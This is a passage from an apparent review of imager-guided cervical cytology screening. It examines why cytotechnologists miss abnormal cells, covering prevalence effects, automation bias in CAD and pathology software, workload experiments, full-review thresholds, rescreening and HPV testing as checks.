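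Reviewers found abnormal cells in the selected fields on most of the slides that guided readers had missed, so it matters why a reader might miss a cell in a field they were shown. Some cells are hard to recognise by any method. Eurocytology, a teaching site, lists small, pale and sparse cells among the causes of false negatives, along with dark, crowded groups that readers mistake for normal glandular cells. There is also good evidence that people miss abnormalities more often when they are rare. The evidence on boredom and misplaced trust in the machine is much weaker, and hardly any of it comes from imagers.

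### When almost everything is normal

Selection should help, because it raises the share of fields that contain something abnormal. Suppose one slide in 20 is abnormal, with abnormal cells in 5 of its 120 fields, and the imager selects 3 of those 5. A cytotechnologist who reads all 20 slides in full sees 2,400 fields, of which 0.2% are abnormal. With the imager, they see 440 fields (22 per slide), of which 0.7% are abnormal. The share more than triples, but 437 of the 440 fields still contain nothing abnormal.

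High-grade abnormalities are even rarer. The Dallas laboratory found HSIL on 4 of 1,500 consecutive slides. A cytotechnologist screening at the laboratory's average of 74.5 slides a day with the ThinPrep imager would see one HSIL slide about every five working days.

Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2011 whether rarity itself makes cytologists miss abnormal cells. They showed microscope photographs to two groups of cervical screening cytologists, one in Boston and one in South Wales. Half of the images were abnormal in one condition, and only 2% or 5% were in the other. The Boston group rated each image on a four-point scale, and the Welsh group also marked where the abnormality was.

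| Group | Abnormal images missed when half were abnormal | Abnormal images missed when 2% or 5% were abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The two groups saw different images, so the table doesn't show that one was better than the other. Within each group, though, the miss rate rose by more than half when abnormalities became rare, which is called the prevalence effect. The low-prevalence figures are less precise, because a set of 1,000 images at 2% prevalence contains only 20 abnormal ones, but both groups showed the same pattern. The task also resembled guided reading in that the cytologists judged isolated views that someone else had selected.

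Some caution about rare events is reasonable. Suppose a nucleus has an appearance 20 times as common in abnormal images as in normal ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the image is abnormal by 20, so the resulting odds can still differ greatly between sets of images, depending on how common abnormal images are in each.

| Share of images that are abnormal | Chance that this image is abnormal |
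|---|---|
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% |

If missing an abnormality is 50 times as bad as reviewing a normal slide in full, the reader should mark any field with more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being abnormal. By that standard, the reader should mark this nucleus for full review in every row of the table. Marking an image only when it is more likely than not to be abnormal is far too strict a rule for screening. A reader who followed it would mark this image at a prevalence of 50% but pass it at 2%.

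The effect was larger when radiologists read real mammograms. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a concentrated session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. They may have been more careful in that session for reasons other than prevalence, such as knowing that it was a test. Still, the result suggests that the prevalence effect is not just a product of artificial laboratory tasks.

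The effect also differs from a lapse in alertness. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments asked people to catch brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, as does a field on the Review Scope. A cytotechnologist can miss an abnormal cell by leaving the field too soon, or by looking straight at the cell and judging it harmless.

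Recognition rates with the ThinPrep imager fit this pattern, although the comparison is rough. In the Sydney study of anal slides, about half were abnormal, and readers recognised the abnormality on an estimated 98% of the relevant slides whose fields showed one. In MAVARIC, about 5.5% of slides had a result other than negative, and the corresponding estimate was 90%. The readers, patients and kinds of slide differed, so prevalence may account for only part of the gap.

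The prevalence effect is a weaker explanation for why guided reading did worse than manual reading in MAVARIC. Both methods used the same slides, so the share of abnormal slides was the same. If the share of abnormal fields is what matters, selection should even have helped the guided readers. The prevalence effect therefore helps to explain why readers pass abnormal cells as normal at all, but something else must explain the additional recognition errors in guided reading.

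Machine selection may change how the reader interprets a dark nucleus. In a full review, most fields contain nothing striking, so a large, dark nucleus stands out. The imager gathers the darkest nuclei from every slide, including normal slides, so a cytotechnologist sees hundreds of harmless examples in a day. This could make a truly abnormal nucleus look ordinary, or it could give the reader better practice at telling abnormal nuclei from harmless ones. No experiment appears to have tested either idea with an imager.

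### What HPV-first screening changes

Slides in an HPV-first programme come mostly from HPV-positive women, so they are abnormal much more often than slides in general screening. If the results from Boston and South Wales apply to these programmes, readers should recognise a larger share of the abnormal cells they see. A miss rate from an older trial such as MAVARIC could then overestimate how much the same reader and imager would miss in an HPV-first programme.

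The likely drawback is more false alarms. In laboratory experiments, non-experts report fewer false positives when targets are rare, so they should report more when targets are common. Cytotechnologists in such a programme also know that every woman whose slide they read tested positive for HPV, which may make them more suspicious of a doubtful cell even before they see how many slides are abnormal.

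Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the share of abnormal slides. Evans, Wolfe and colleagues warned in 2011 that high-grade lesions would become less common as vaccinated women reached screening age. An HPV-first laboratory may therefore start with a higher share of abnormal slides than a traditional one and see that share fall over the years. Laboratories in the United States and Germany that still read many routine Pap slides don't have the higher starting share to offset the decline.

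### Monotony and concentration

Kitchener and colleagues report that the cytoscreeners in MAVARIC generally found guided reading more monotonous than manual reading and preferred manual. Their opinions are useful because they had worked with both methods, but they don't establish that boredom caused the misses. The trial report's summary doesn't connect individual readers' opinions with their error rates.

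Guided readers also got through many more slides a day. A cytoscreener could find the work monotonous because each slide follows the same short routine, or because there are so many more slides. Cutting the workload might help, but only if the number of slides is the cause.

Haste within each field may not be the explanation. In MAVARIC, guided reading took 38–44% less time per slide, but a guided ThinPrep reader looks at 82% fewer fields. If handling and reporting took a third of the manual reading time, and the same number of minutes with the imager, guided readers would have had roughly twice as long for each field. If handling and reporting took half the manual reading time, the time per field would have been about the same. These estimates ignore the occasional full review after a suspicious finding, which would leave slightly less time for the selected fields.

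Inexperience is another possible cause, but the misses occurred at a fairly even rate over MAVARIC's three years. If the imagers' newness had been the main problem, misses should have become less common. This counts against a steep learning curve but doesn't rule out a gentle one. Guided reading missed 83 cases that manual reading found, or about 28 a year, so a decline from 31 in the first year to 25 in the third could easily be due to chance. Monotony or rarity would be expected to produce a steady miss rate, since practice removes neither. A permanent loss of context from seeing only selected fields would also fit.

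Manufacturers have presented the same change in the task as an advantage. In a trade article soon after the ThinPrep imager's approval, James Linder, Cytyc's chief medical officer, argued that a cytotechnologist could concentrate on classifying cells because the machine had already located the objects of greatest interest. Cytotechnologists in the approval trial reported less fatigue and liked focusing their expertise on particular fields. Linder wrote that laboratories using the system also reported less fatigue, better accuracy and higher productivity.

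This account of the benefit is plausible because scanning 120 fields for something usually absent is tiring, and a person who has spent less effort searching may have more attention left for a difficult nucleus. The better recognition of glandular cells in the selected fields supports part of the argument, but the pathologists in those studies were not screening long runs of normal slides.

The reports of fatigue and monotony don't necessarily conflict, because work can be less tiring and more boring. The circumstances also differed. Linder was promoting a new product that many of its users had only recently adopted, while the Manchester staff used imagers in a three-year trial. Neither group's comments show how many abnormal cells a bored or rested reader misses.

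### Prompts and gates

People may search less carefully when they believe that a machine has already found what matters. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for undue reliance on a machine's output. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion. The risk depends on how the machine presents its results.

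Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography prompts the radiologist by marking suspicious places on the image. The radiologist can still search the whole mammogram and recall a woman because of something the software left unmarked. The cervical cytology imager initially shows the reader only the fields it has selected, so the reader cannot see a cell elsewhere on the slide without going beyond those fields.

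One of the clearest experiments on faulty prompts comes from mammography. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer, with the output of R2 ImageChecker, a commercial computer-aided detection (CAD) program. The researchers deliberately included many cancers on which the software had failed. It had marked 10 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and left 9 unmarked. When the readers did unexpectedly badly, the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the prompts.

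| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases without marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with prompts recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 68% for readers without prompts. The gap was widest for unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers later examined the cancers with their locations revealed, and from these readers' comments the researchers judged that six cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, the figures were 61% with prompts and 73% without, still a statistically significant difference.

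Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead readers in two ways. Readers may have stopped searching early because they took an unmarked mammogram to be normal. Or they may have noticed an abnormality and reinterpreted it as harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The program was designed to help readers find abnormalities, but they may also have used it to judge whether an abnormality mattered.

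Another possible explanation is that readers with prompts were more reluctant to recall anyone, since they recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The groups differed by 9 percentage points on correctly marked cancers and by 25 points on unmarked ones. If general reluctance accounts for 9 points in both cases, about 16 points remain for the unmarked cancers. This subtraction is crude, but it suggests that the missing marks also did some harm.

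The case mix also exaggerated the problem. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, compared with about 16 of 60 in the larger trial that preceded these studies. In that trial, prompts made no significant difference to readers' average performance. The readers in the follow-up had all taken part in the earlier trial and had learned to expect a fairly sensitive program. Only ten answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them had not noticed how much worse the software had become and thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

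Some of this carries over to an imager, but readers have less chance to correct an imager's failures. Even with misleading output, readers recalled 21% of the cancers that the CAD software had left unmarked. If an imager leaves all the abnormal cells outside its fields and the reader finds the fields normal, the cells will be missed unless someone looks at the rest of the slide. But estimates from MAVARIC suggest that the imagers' fields missed all the abnormal cells on only about 3% of the abnormal slides that manual readers had recognised, a much lower failure rate than that of the CAD prompts.

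A cytotechnologist who expects the important object to be in the middle of a ThinPrep field may check it, find it harmless and move on without examining the edges. Missing an abnormal cell there would be the clearest ThinPrep example of the omission errors that Alberdi and colleagues describe. However, the count of misses at the edge of the field, described earlier, gives no good evidence that this happens.

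The second mechanism probably applies less. An unmarked mammogram implies that the software found nothing suspicious, but the ThinPrep imager shows 22 fields on every slide and doesn't indicate whether any of them is abnormal. A reader who relies on it too much is more likely to be mistaken about what lies outside the fields. FocalPoint's slide score is closer to an assessment, and a reader who knew that a slide had scored low might dismiss a doubtful cell.

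### Recent experiments in pathology

Newer pathology software often suggests an answer, so recent experiments have mainly tested whether experts follow bad advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI estimate at least two weeks later. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

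The AI improved performance overall, but Rosbach and colleagues measured an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI when time was short. More experienced experts relied on it less. The researchers say no one had previously studied automation bias in AI-assisted pathology in this way.

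Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) studied a diagnosis closer to cervical cytology in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight pathologists graded 115 biopsies from the larynx, with and without AI, in random order. The biopsies ranged from normal tissue through low-grade and high-grade precancer to invasive cancer. With AI, sensitivity for cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, or about 19 fewer misses across 312 readings of cancer slides.

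Of the 35 misses that remained with AI, 19 were on slides that the model had also got wrong. Pathologists had diagnosed the cancer correctly without AI in only five of those 19 readings. Those five are troubling, but the other 14 may be due more to difficult slides than to misplaced trust. The model had given low confidence scores to all its wrong predictions on these slides, but the less experienced pathologists tended to follow those predictions anyway.

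Experience gave radiologists limited protection against wrong suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the very experienced and from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The experiment shows how strongly advice can influence experts, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in practice.

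All three experiments involved explicit suggestions, whereas the ThinPrep imager doesn't name a grade or offer a percentage. The experiments are therefore better evidence about newer diagnostic software than about location-guided screening. An aid's errors alone are not enough to judge it by, since experts in both pathology studies did better with help even though it sometimes misled them. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a July 2026 paper on software for prostate biopsies, still describes automation bias in pathology as "incompletely characterised".

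### What remains untested on imagers

Eye tracking could help separate failures of search from failures of judgement. A mark around an abnormal cell might help a reader whose gaze never reaches it, but training in difficult cell patterns would be more useful for one who looks at the cell for several seconds and moves on. Mukherjee, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Eye tracking in cytotechnology education*, recorded the eye movements of 16 students at three points in a one-year course, and of three qualified cytotechnologists, as they assessed 25 still images. Other researchers have recorded eye and slide movements during manual reading of liquid-based samples. None of these studies appears to have recorded a cytotechnologist's eye movements during review of fields selected by an imager.

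No one appears to have varied how common abnormal slides are in imager-guided reading while keeping the slides and readers the same. A laboratory could do this much as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did, by slowly adding known abnormal slides to routine guided reading and later having the same readers assess them in a set where half the slides were abnormal. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) studied three cytotechnologists on the ThinPrep imager as their output rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, but that experiment concerned workload.

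MAVARIC compared two complete ways of working, so it can't separate the effects of the restricted view from those of monotony, faster reading or trust in the machine's selection. Testing the restricted view itself would require showing readers the same selected fields with and without free access to the surrounding slide. Including slides with abnormal cells only at the edges of fields would show whether readers concentrate too much on the central object.

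## When someone looks beyond the selected fields

A person may look beyond the selected fields because something in them prompts a full manual review, or because the laboratory has a separate check that sends the slide for a second reading regardless of what the fields contain. Only the separate checks can reliably reach abnormal cells that the imager left out.

### What counts as a finding

One marked field is enough to send a slide to full review. The manufacturer leaves it to the laboratory, not the imager, to decide whether a field should be marked, and in practice each cytotechnologist makes that decision slide by slide.

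The best-known experiment on imagers and workload, reported in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010), took place in an Indianapolis laboratory with a low threshold for full review. Its cytotechnologists fully reviewed a slide if the 22 fields contained any change in the nuclei, even one they thought was a harmless reaction. At their normal speed, the three cytotechnologists in the experiment fully reviewed 25.2% of slides and found 10.4% of all slides abnormal, so more than half of their full reviews ended with a normal result.

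The three readers shared a policy but applied different thresholds for full review. One fully reviewed 30.8% of slides, another 23.2% and the third 20.4%. Each had read more than 850 slides, so chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Laboratories differ much more. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an Irish laboratory that fully reviewed only 3% of its slides, while three cytotechnologists using FocalPoint GS at another laboratory started at 38%. Some of this difference reflects the patients, since the FocalPoint readers found abnormalities on 15.5% of their slides. But if every abnormal slide gets a full review, a rate of 3% means that at most 3% of slides can be abnormal, and that very few slides can have been fully reviewed because of doubtful fields that turned out to be harmless.

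A full review can also change the grade. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, which Elsheikh and colleagues cite, 10.5% of the LSIL cases had been graded ASC-US before the full review. The most abnormal cells were not always in the 22 fields.

Laboratories can check their threshold for reporting ASC-US, but not their threshold for looking beyond the selected fields. Russell, Bonfiglio and colleagues, in *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System does not alter the frequency*, describe how a laboratory in Rochester, New York, tested women with ASC-US for HPV and tried to keep the share of positive results near 50%. A much lower share would suggest that readers were reporting too many harmless changes, and a much higher share would suggest that they were dismissing too many real ones. Between July 2006 and June 2007, readers reported ASC-US on 4.23% of imager-read slides and 4.20% of manually read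 slides. Of the women tested, 47.4% and 50.2%, respectively, had HPV.

This feedback covers only slides reported as ASC-US. A cytotechnologist who sees a doubtful nucleus in a field and decides not to mark it gets no HPV result to show whether that decision was right.

### Why the trigger can't correct a location error

Suppose a slide's only abnormal cells lie outside the 22 fields. The cytotechnologist doesn't see them and so has nothing to mark, however low the threshold. The slide will get a full review only if something else in the fields looks odd, such as a group of healing cells.

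The Indianapolis figures allow a rough estimate of how often such luck might help. Of every 1,000 slides, 252 got a full review and 104 were abnormal. If all the abnormal slides were among those reviewed, 148 of the 896 normal slides also got a full review, or about one in six. A slide with hidden abnormal cells and otherwise ordinary fields would have had roughly the same chance of a full review. The chance would be higher if the lesion came with inflammation that made the fields look unusual.

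Greater skill at judging cells doesn't improve the odds of finding a lesion that lies entirely outside the fields. A perfectly accurate reader, who marks only abnormal cells, would never find such a lesion, whereas a reader who marks many harmless cells would sometimes find one during the resulting reviews. A low threshold for marking cells therefore offers some protection against location errors, but it also leads to many unproductive reviews.

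The Indianapolis laboratory also encouraged its cytotechnologists to look beyond the fields even without a trigger. They looked briefly just outside the edges of each field and, if the fields contained no cells from the cervical canal or no organisms, searched quickly for them elsewhere. These brief checks could reveal an abnormal cell near a selected field, but they could not replace a full review.

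### What happened when readers sped up

The experiment by Elsheikh et al. lasted eight weeks and covered 9,667 slides. The three cytotechnologists had 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15% above that pace, but set no compulsory minimum. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

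| | Usual speed | Final phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 0.31 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | – |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% | < 0.001 |
| Abnormal results | 10.4% | 8.3% | < 0.001 |
| HSIL | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.37 |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% | 0.08 |

The false-negative fraction is the share of all abnormal slides that colleagues found on rescreening. It nearly doubled, but the number of missed slides rose only from 11 to 21, which could be chance. The apparent fall in HSIL is even weaker evidence, since each phase had 24 cases.

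The share of slide area that a person saw can be estimated from the full-review rate. If f is the share of slides that get a full review, and the reader sees 22 of 120 fields on the others, the average share seen is

f + (1 − f) × 22/120.

This gives an average of 39% at the usual speed and 35% in the final phase, or 45% and 42% if the 22 fields cover 27% of the area instead. Individual slides were either seen in full or mostly unseen, and by the final phase four in five were mostly unseen. The true fall was also somewhat larger than these figures show, because the cytotechnologists stopped taking quick looks outside the fields.

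In Elsheikh and colleagues' data, doing fewer full reviews seems to explain less than half of the cytotechnologists' gain in speed, although they describe it as the main reason. If a full review adds 120 fields to the original 22, the average number of fields viewed per slide fell by 12%, from 52 to 46, while the time per slide fell by 26%. The cytotechnologists must also have moved through the fields faster or spent less time on everything else.

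The full reviews that readers gave up seem to have included some that would have led to an abnormal result. If readers had dropped only reviews that would have ended normally, a larger share of the remaining reviews would have led to an abnormal result, but the share stayed at about 41%. This is only suggestive because the slides in the two phases came from different women, but it fits the interviews that the researchers held four days after the experiment.

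In those interviews, the cytotechnologists said they had raised their threshold as they went faster, treating reactive changes as normal and ignoring subtle signs that would usually have led them to a full review. Two used a timer to keep pace. They stopped showing one another difficult cases because it took too long, and sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients and said they could not work at that speed routinely.

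HPV results support their account of a higher threshold. Among women with atypical squamous cells, the share with high-risk HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh later presented this as evidence that the missed abnormalities were real. But the same figures imply that atypical results per 1,000 slides fell only from 32 to 29 in HPV-positive women, compared with 35 to 20 in HPV-negative women. Most of the lost results were therefore in women with little risk of precancer, so the fall in abnormal findings probably overstates the harm.

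The size of that fall is also uncertain. The cytotechnologists' individual totals for the final phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, but the combined results list 300 abnormal slides and a rate of 8.3%. If 300 were correct, the rate would be 9.7%, and a difference from 10.4% at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. With 267, a difference at least as large as that between 8.6% and 10.4% would arise by chance about one time in 60. The lower count is more credible because it matches the percentages for each person, but neither count gives a p-value below 0.001.

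The researchers also found that the rise in the false-negative fraction became significant when they tripled the number of misses, reasoning that rescreening catches only about 30% of them. Tripling may give a better estimate of how many slides the readers missed, but it doesn't make the comparison more certain, because the evidence is still 11 slides in one phase and 21 in the other.

A repeat of the experiment with FocalPoint GS had larger effects. Elsheikh (2012) presented the results to an advisory committee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. Three cytotechnologists at a different laboratory increased their output from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day over six weeks. Full reviews fell from 38% to 19%, and abnormal results from 15.5% to 10.5%.

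Two laboratories with different imagers reached the same basic finding, which makes it more credible. But the experiments involved six people, and the fastest phase always came last, so tiredness from the preceding weeks could have contributed. The readers in Indianapolis also knew that colleagues would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. The experiments are good evidence that readers under pressure look beyond the fields less often, but weaker evidence of how much precancer they miss as a result.

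### A minimum rate of full review

In response to this research, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories fully review at least 15% of imaged slides or twice the percentage of slides with an abnormality, whichever is greater (Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues, 2013, *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening*). The minimum rises above 15% only when more than 7.5% of slides are abnormal. It would be 15% at the 6.3% abnormality rate that Murphy and colleagues report for the ThinPrep imager, and 20% at a rate of 10%.

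The society reasoned that full reviews and abnormal findings both tend to fall as readers speed up. The way American laboratories count workload also discourages full reviews, because a full review raises a slide's count from 0.5 to 1.5. The society recommends that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day by this count. Elsheikh (2015) gives an example in which 20% of slides get a full review, so a cytotechnologist reaches 70 after reading 100 actual slides (80 at 0.5 and 20 at 1.5). If only 3% got a full review, the same limit would allow 132.

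By this count, the Indianapolis readers examined 66 slides a day at their usual speed and 83 in the final phase. The first figure is within the society's recommended average of 70, and the second exceeds it but is well under the legal limit of 100. The experiment therefore gives some support to the society's stricter figure, although it can't establish that 70 is exactly right.

High daily slide limits are also a concern because they leave little time per field. Elsheikh told the CDC's committee that at 200 slides in eight hours, handling and computer work would leave 53 seconds for each slide's 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. That calculation allows no time for full reviews. At 100 slides a day, the reader would have 8.9 seconds per field.

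A weakness of the recommended minimum is that it falls when readers miss more abnormalities. In the final phase at Indianapolis, the minimum, twice the abnormality rate, was 16.6%, and the full-review rate of 20.1% was comfortably above it. If the minimum had been based on the abnormality rate at the usual speed, it would have been 20.8%, and the readers would have fallen just short. With FocalPoint, the minimum would have dropped from 31% to 21% as the readers found fewer abnormalities. A laboratory would do better to base the minimum on what its readers find at their usual speed.

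The overall rate also doesn't show whether readers chose the right slides for full review. It is most useful as a warning, since a sudden drop suggests that the threshold has changed. In a survey Elsheikh presented, 25% of non-hospital laboratories and 20% of hospital laboratories fully reviewed fewer than 15% of their slides. Only 31 laboratories took part, and most large commercial ones did not, so the national figures could have been quite different.

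### Checks that don't wait for a trigger

The independent checks differ in how they select slides and how much of the slide anyone sees.

| Check | Which slides or women | What it covers outside the fields |
|---|---|---|
| US 10% rescreening | At least a tenth of negative slides | The whole slide, if the second reading is manual |
| British rapid review | All slides called negative or inadequate | The whole slide, but very quickly |
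| FocalPoint quality control | Negative slides that the machine ranks as more suspicious | The whole slide, if the second reading is manual |
| Review for high-risk women | Negative slides from women with earlier abnormalities, for example | The whole slide, if the laboratory requires a manual reading |
| HPV testing | Women tested for the virus | No part of the slide; it tests fluid from the sample |

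American laboratories have to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists call negative. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) requires a pathologist, a supervisor or a cytotechnologist with three years' experience to do this. The New York State Department of Health (2016) proposed selecting slides at random from the total caseload and including some from women at increased risk of cervical cancer.

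A second look at the same 22 fields would catch recognition errors but could not find cells outside those fields. FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* assumes that the quality-control reading is manual. It counts the reading as one slide of workload because the rescreener is not expected to review the fields again. In that case, the check covers the rest of the slide.

However, a random 10% sample would include only 10 of every 100 missed slides on average, and rescreening would find three of them if it catches 30% of the misses it examines. Choosing slides from high-risk women improves the yield. If these made up a tenth of the negative slides but 40 of the 100 misses, rescreening all of them would find 12 at the same 30% rate. The sample also helps measure how well each cytotechnologist reads, and New York lists it among the grounds for setting a person's workload limit.

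In August 2026, New York proposed raising that limit from 80 to 100 gynaecological slides in 24 hours, based on eight hours spent examining slides. The proposal leaves the 10% rule unchanged, so a laboratory that reads more slides would rescreen more of them, but each missed slide would have the same small chance of being rescreened.

British laboratories instead looked briefly at every negative slide. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, traces the routine use of this check, called rapid rescreening, to a 1995 proposal. Experts recommended spending 60 seconds on every slide called negative or inadequate instead of rereading 10% at normal speed, because studies had found the quick look as sensitive in preventing false negatives. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used rapid rescreening.

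Rereading one in ten negative slides could take about as long as reviewing every slide for 60 seconds. The Sydney cytologists in Davey and colleagues' timing study took 10.6 minutes to read and report a conventional smear, so rereading one in ten would average about 64 seconds per negative slide. At a 30% success rate, that would catch 3% of all misses. The 60-second review would do better if it recognised more than 3% of the missed abnormalities, which is a low threshold.

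A 60-second rapid review allows only half a second for each of the 120 fields in a full ThinPrep review. The reviewer can notice a conspicuous group outside the selected fields, but will easily miss a few small cells. Abnormal slides are also rarer at this stage because the first reader has removed most of them, and people miss more abnormalities when they are rare. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their reviewers by slipping in slides known to be abnormal. MAVARIC included rapid review in the final result for guided reading, so the trial's shortfall remained despite this check.

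Some laboratories do the quick look before the normal reading, when no colleague has yet passed the slide. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that cytotechnologists at McGill University in Montreal spent 45–90 seconds on each of 51,792 conventional smears for this first look. The laboratory left out smears from high-risk women because a pathologist reviewed all of those, including any the first reader had called negative.

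Laboratories can use FocalPoint's ranking to choose which slides to rescreen. The idea goes back to the AutoPap 300 QC. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* explains that American laboratories used it in the 1990s to choose manually screened smears for a second look. A slide with a high score and a negative report is a good place to look for recognition errors, because the score conflicts with the reader's finding.

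Machine selection is less well suited to finding the machine's own mistakes. If FocalPoint fails to detect the abnormal cells on a slide, those cells are likely to be missing from the 10 fields and to add little to the slide's score, so the slide may rank too low to be selected for quality control. A random sample avoids this problem because every negative slide has the same chance of selection.

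A woman's history also provides information that the imager doesn't have. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports a 2022 survey by the College of American Pathologists on which women laboratories consider high-risk when selecting slides for a second reading. An untreated abnormal Pap test in the previous year counted at 78.5% of laboratories, and an abnormal biopsy at 67.3%. The same woman might therefore get a second reading at one laboratory and not at another. A woman with no earlier abnormality on record, perhaps because a previous slide was missed, gets no extra protection.

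### What an HPV test can catch

An HPV test can flag a woman whose abnormal cells were outside the selected fields, or were in them but looked normal to the reader. If the sample contains enough of the virus's genetic material, the test can also help when none of the lesion's cells reached the slide, a case that rereading the slide cannot catch.

At Rochester, a woman had an HPV test only if her slide was reported as ASC-US. A woman whose abnormal cells the reader had missed got no HPV test, so testing in this order can't correct a false negative. If every woman has both tests, or the HPV test comes first, the HPV result doesn't depend on what the reader finds.

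Testing with both Pap and HPV tests is common in the United States. In a survey reported in CAP Today's *Impact of primary HPV testing on cytology lab statistical analysis*, 66% of responding laboratories used both for more than 40% of their Pap tests. In 28.6% of laboratories, cytologists knew the HPV result before they read the slide. A positive result might make them more likely to mark a doubtful field, and a negative one might reassure them too much. According to CAP Today, nobody has yet established whether knowing the result biases the reading.

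A positive HPV test doesn't locate or grade the lesion. If the slide is falsely negative, a woman with a positive HPV test may return for another test later instead of going straight to colposcopy. HPV testing also misses some disease, but its misses have little to do with which fields the imager selects, so it is the most independent check on guided reading.

### What reading everything adds

The most thorough check is to reread every negative slide in full. In the study by Martin and colleagues described earlier, this second reading sent 674 of 3,340 slides to a cytopathologist and changed 181 results (5.4%) to abnormal.

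The 5.4% is the share of negative slides that changed category. Martin and colleagues call it a false-negative rate, a term that usually means the share of people with a disease whom a test misses. Calculating the usual rate also requires the number of abnormal slides the first reading caught. If that reading had called 10% of all slides abnormal, it would have caught 371 alongside the 3,340 negatives, and the 181 misses would be a third of all abnormal slides, caught and missed. If it had called 5% abnormal, the misses would be half.

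Those fractions are less alarming than they sound, because they are calculated as if the second reading were correct, and most of its new findings were only ASC-US. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, a 2025 review, makes a similar objection to measuring missed disease by rapid review, because it is another subjective reading and tissue doesn't confirm the result. For CIN2+, the usual rate remains unknown because women whose slides stayed negative did not routinely have biopsies.

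Other rereadings changed far fewer results.

| Slides reread | Who reread them | Changed to abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, 3,340 | The same cytotechnologist | 181 (5.4%) |
| Elsheikh and colleagues, about 2,500 at usual speed | Colleagues | 11 (0.4%) |
| Elsheikh and colleagues, about 2,800 in the final phase | Colleagues | 21 (0.7%) |
| Chivukula and colleagues, 3,400 | The same cytotechnologists | 4 (0.12%) |

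Elsheikh and colleagues don't specify how the Indianapolis rescreeners read the slides. The rescreeners may have used the imager themselves, which would have given them little chance of finding cells outside the selected fields. The laboratory's low threshold at the first reading would also have left fewer borderline cells to find.

The Pittsburgh study at Magee-Womens Hospital has a different problem, because staff may not have reread all 3,400 slides. Chivukula and colleagues report that cytotechnologists found two of the four missed LSIL cases because the women had earlier abnormal Pap tests, and the other two through random screening. Neither the history nor the random selection should have mattered if staff had reread every slide. The four cases may therefore have come from the laboratory's ordinary quality checks, in which case the 0.12% figure could be too low. One woman had CIN1 on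 biopsy, another had a negative scraping from the cervical canal, and the other two had no biopsy.

Chivukula and colleagues define the false-negative rate as Martin and colleagues do. The laboratory called about 14.5% of its imaged slides abnormal that year, so 3,400 negatives would correspond to roughly 580 abnormal slides. Four misses would then give a conventional false-negative rate of about 0.7%, if the rereading was complete.

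Neither study found any HSIL among the negatives. If both rereadings were complete, finding no cases in 6,740 slides would rule out a rate much above 0.45 per 1,000. That result is still compatible with MAVARIC's estimate of 0.4 location errors in CIN2+ cases per 1,000 women. Total rescreening would need to cover many more slides to show that high-grade cells are hardly ever hidden.

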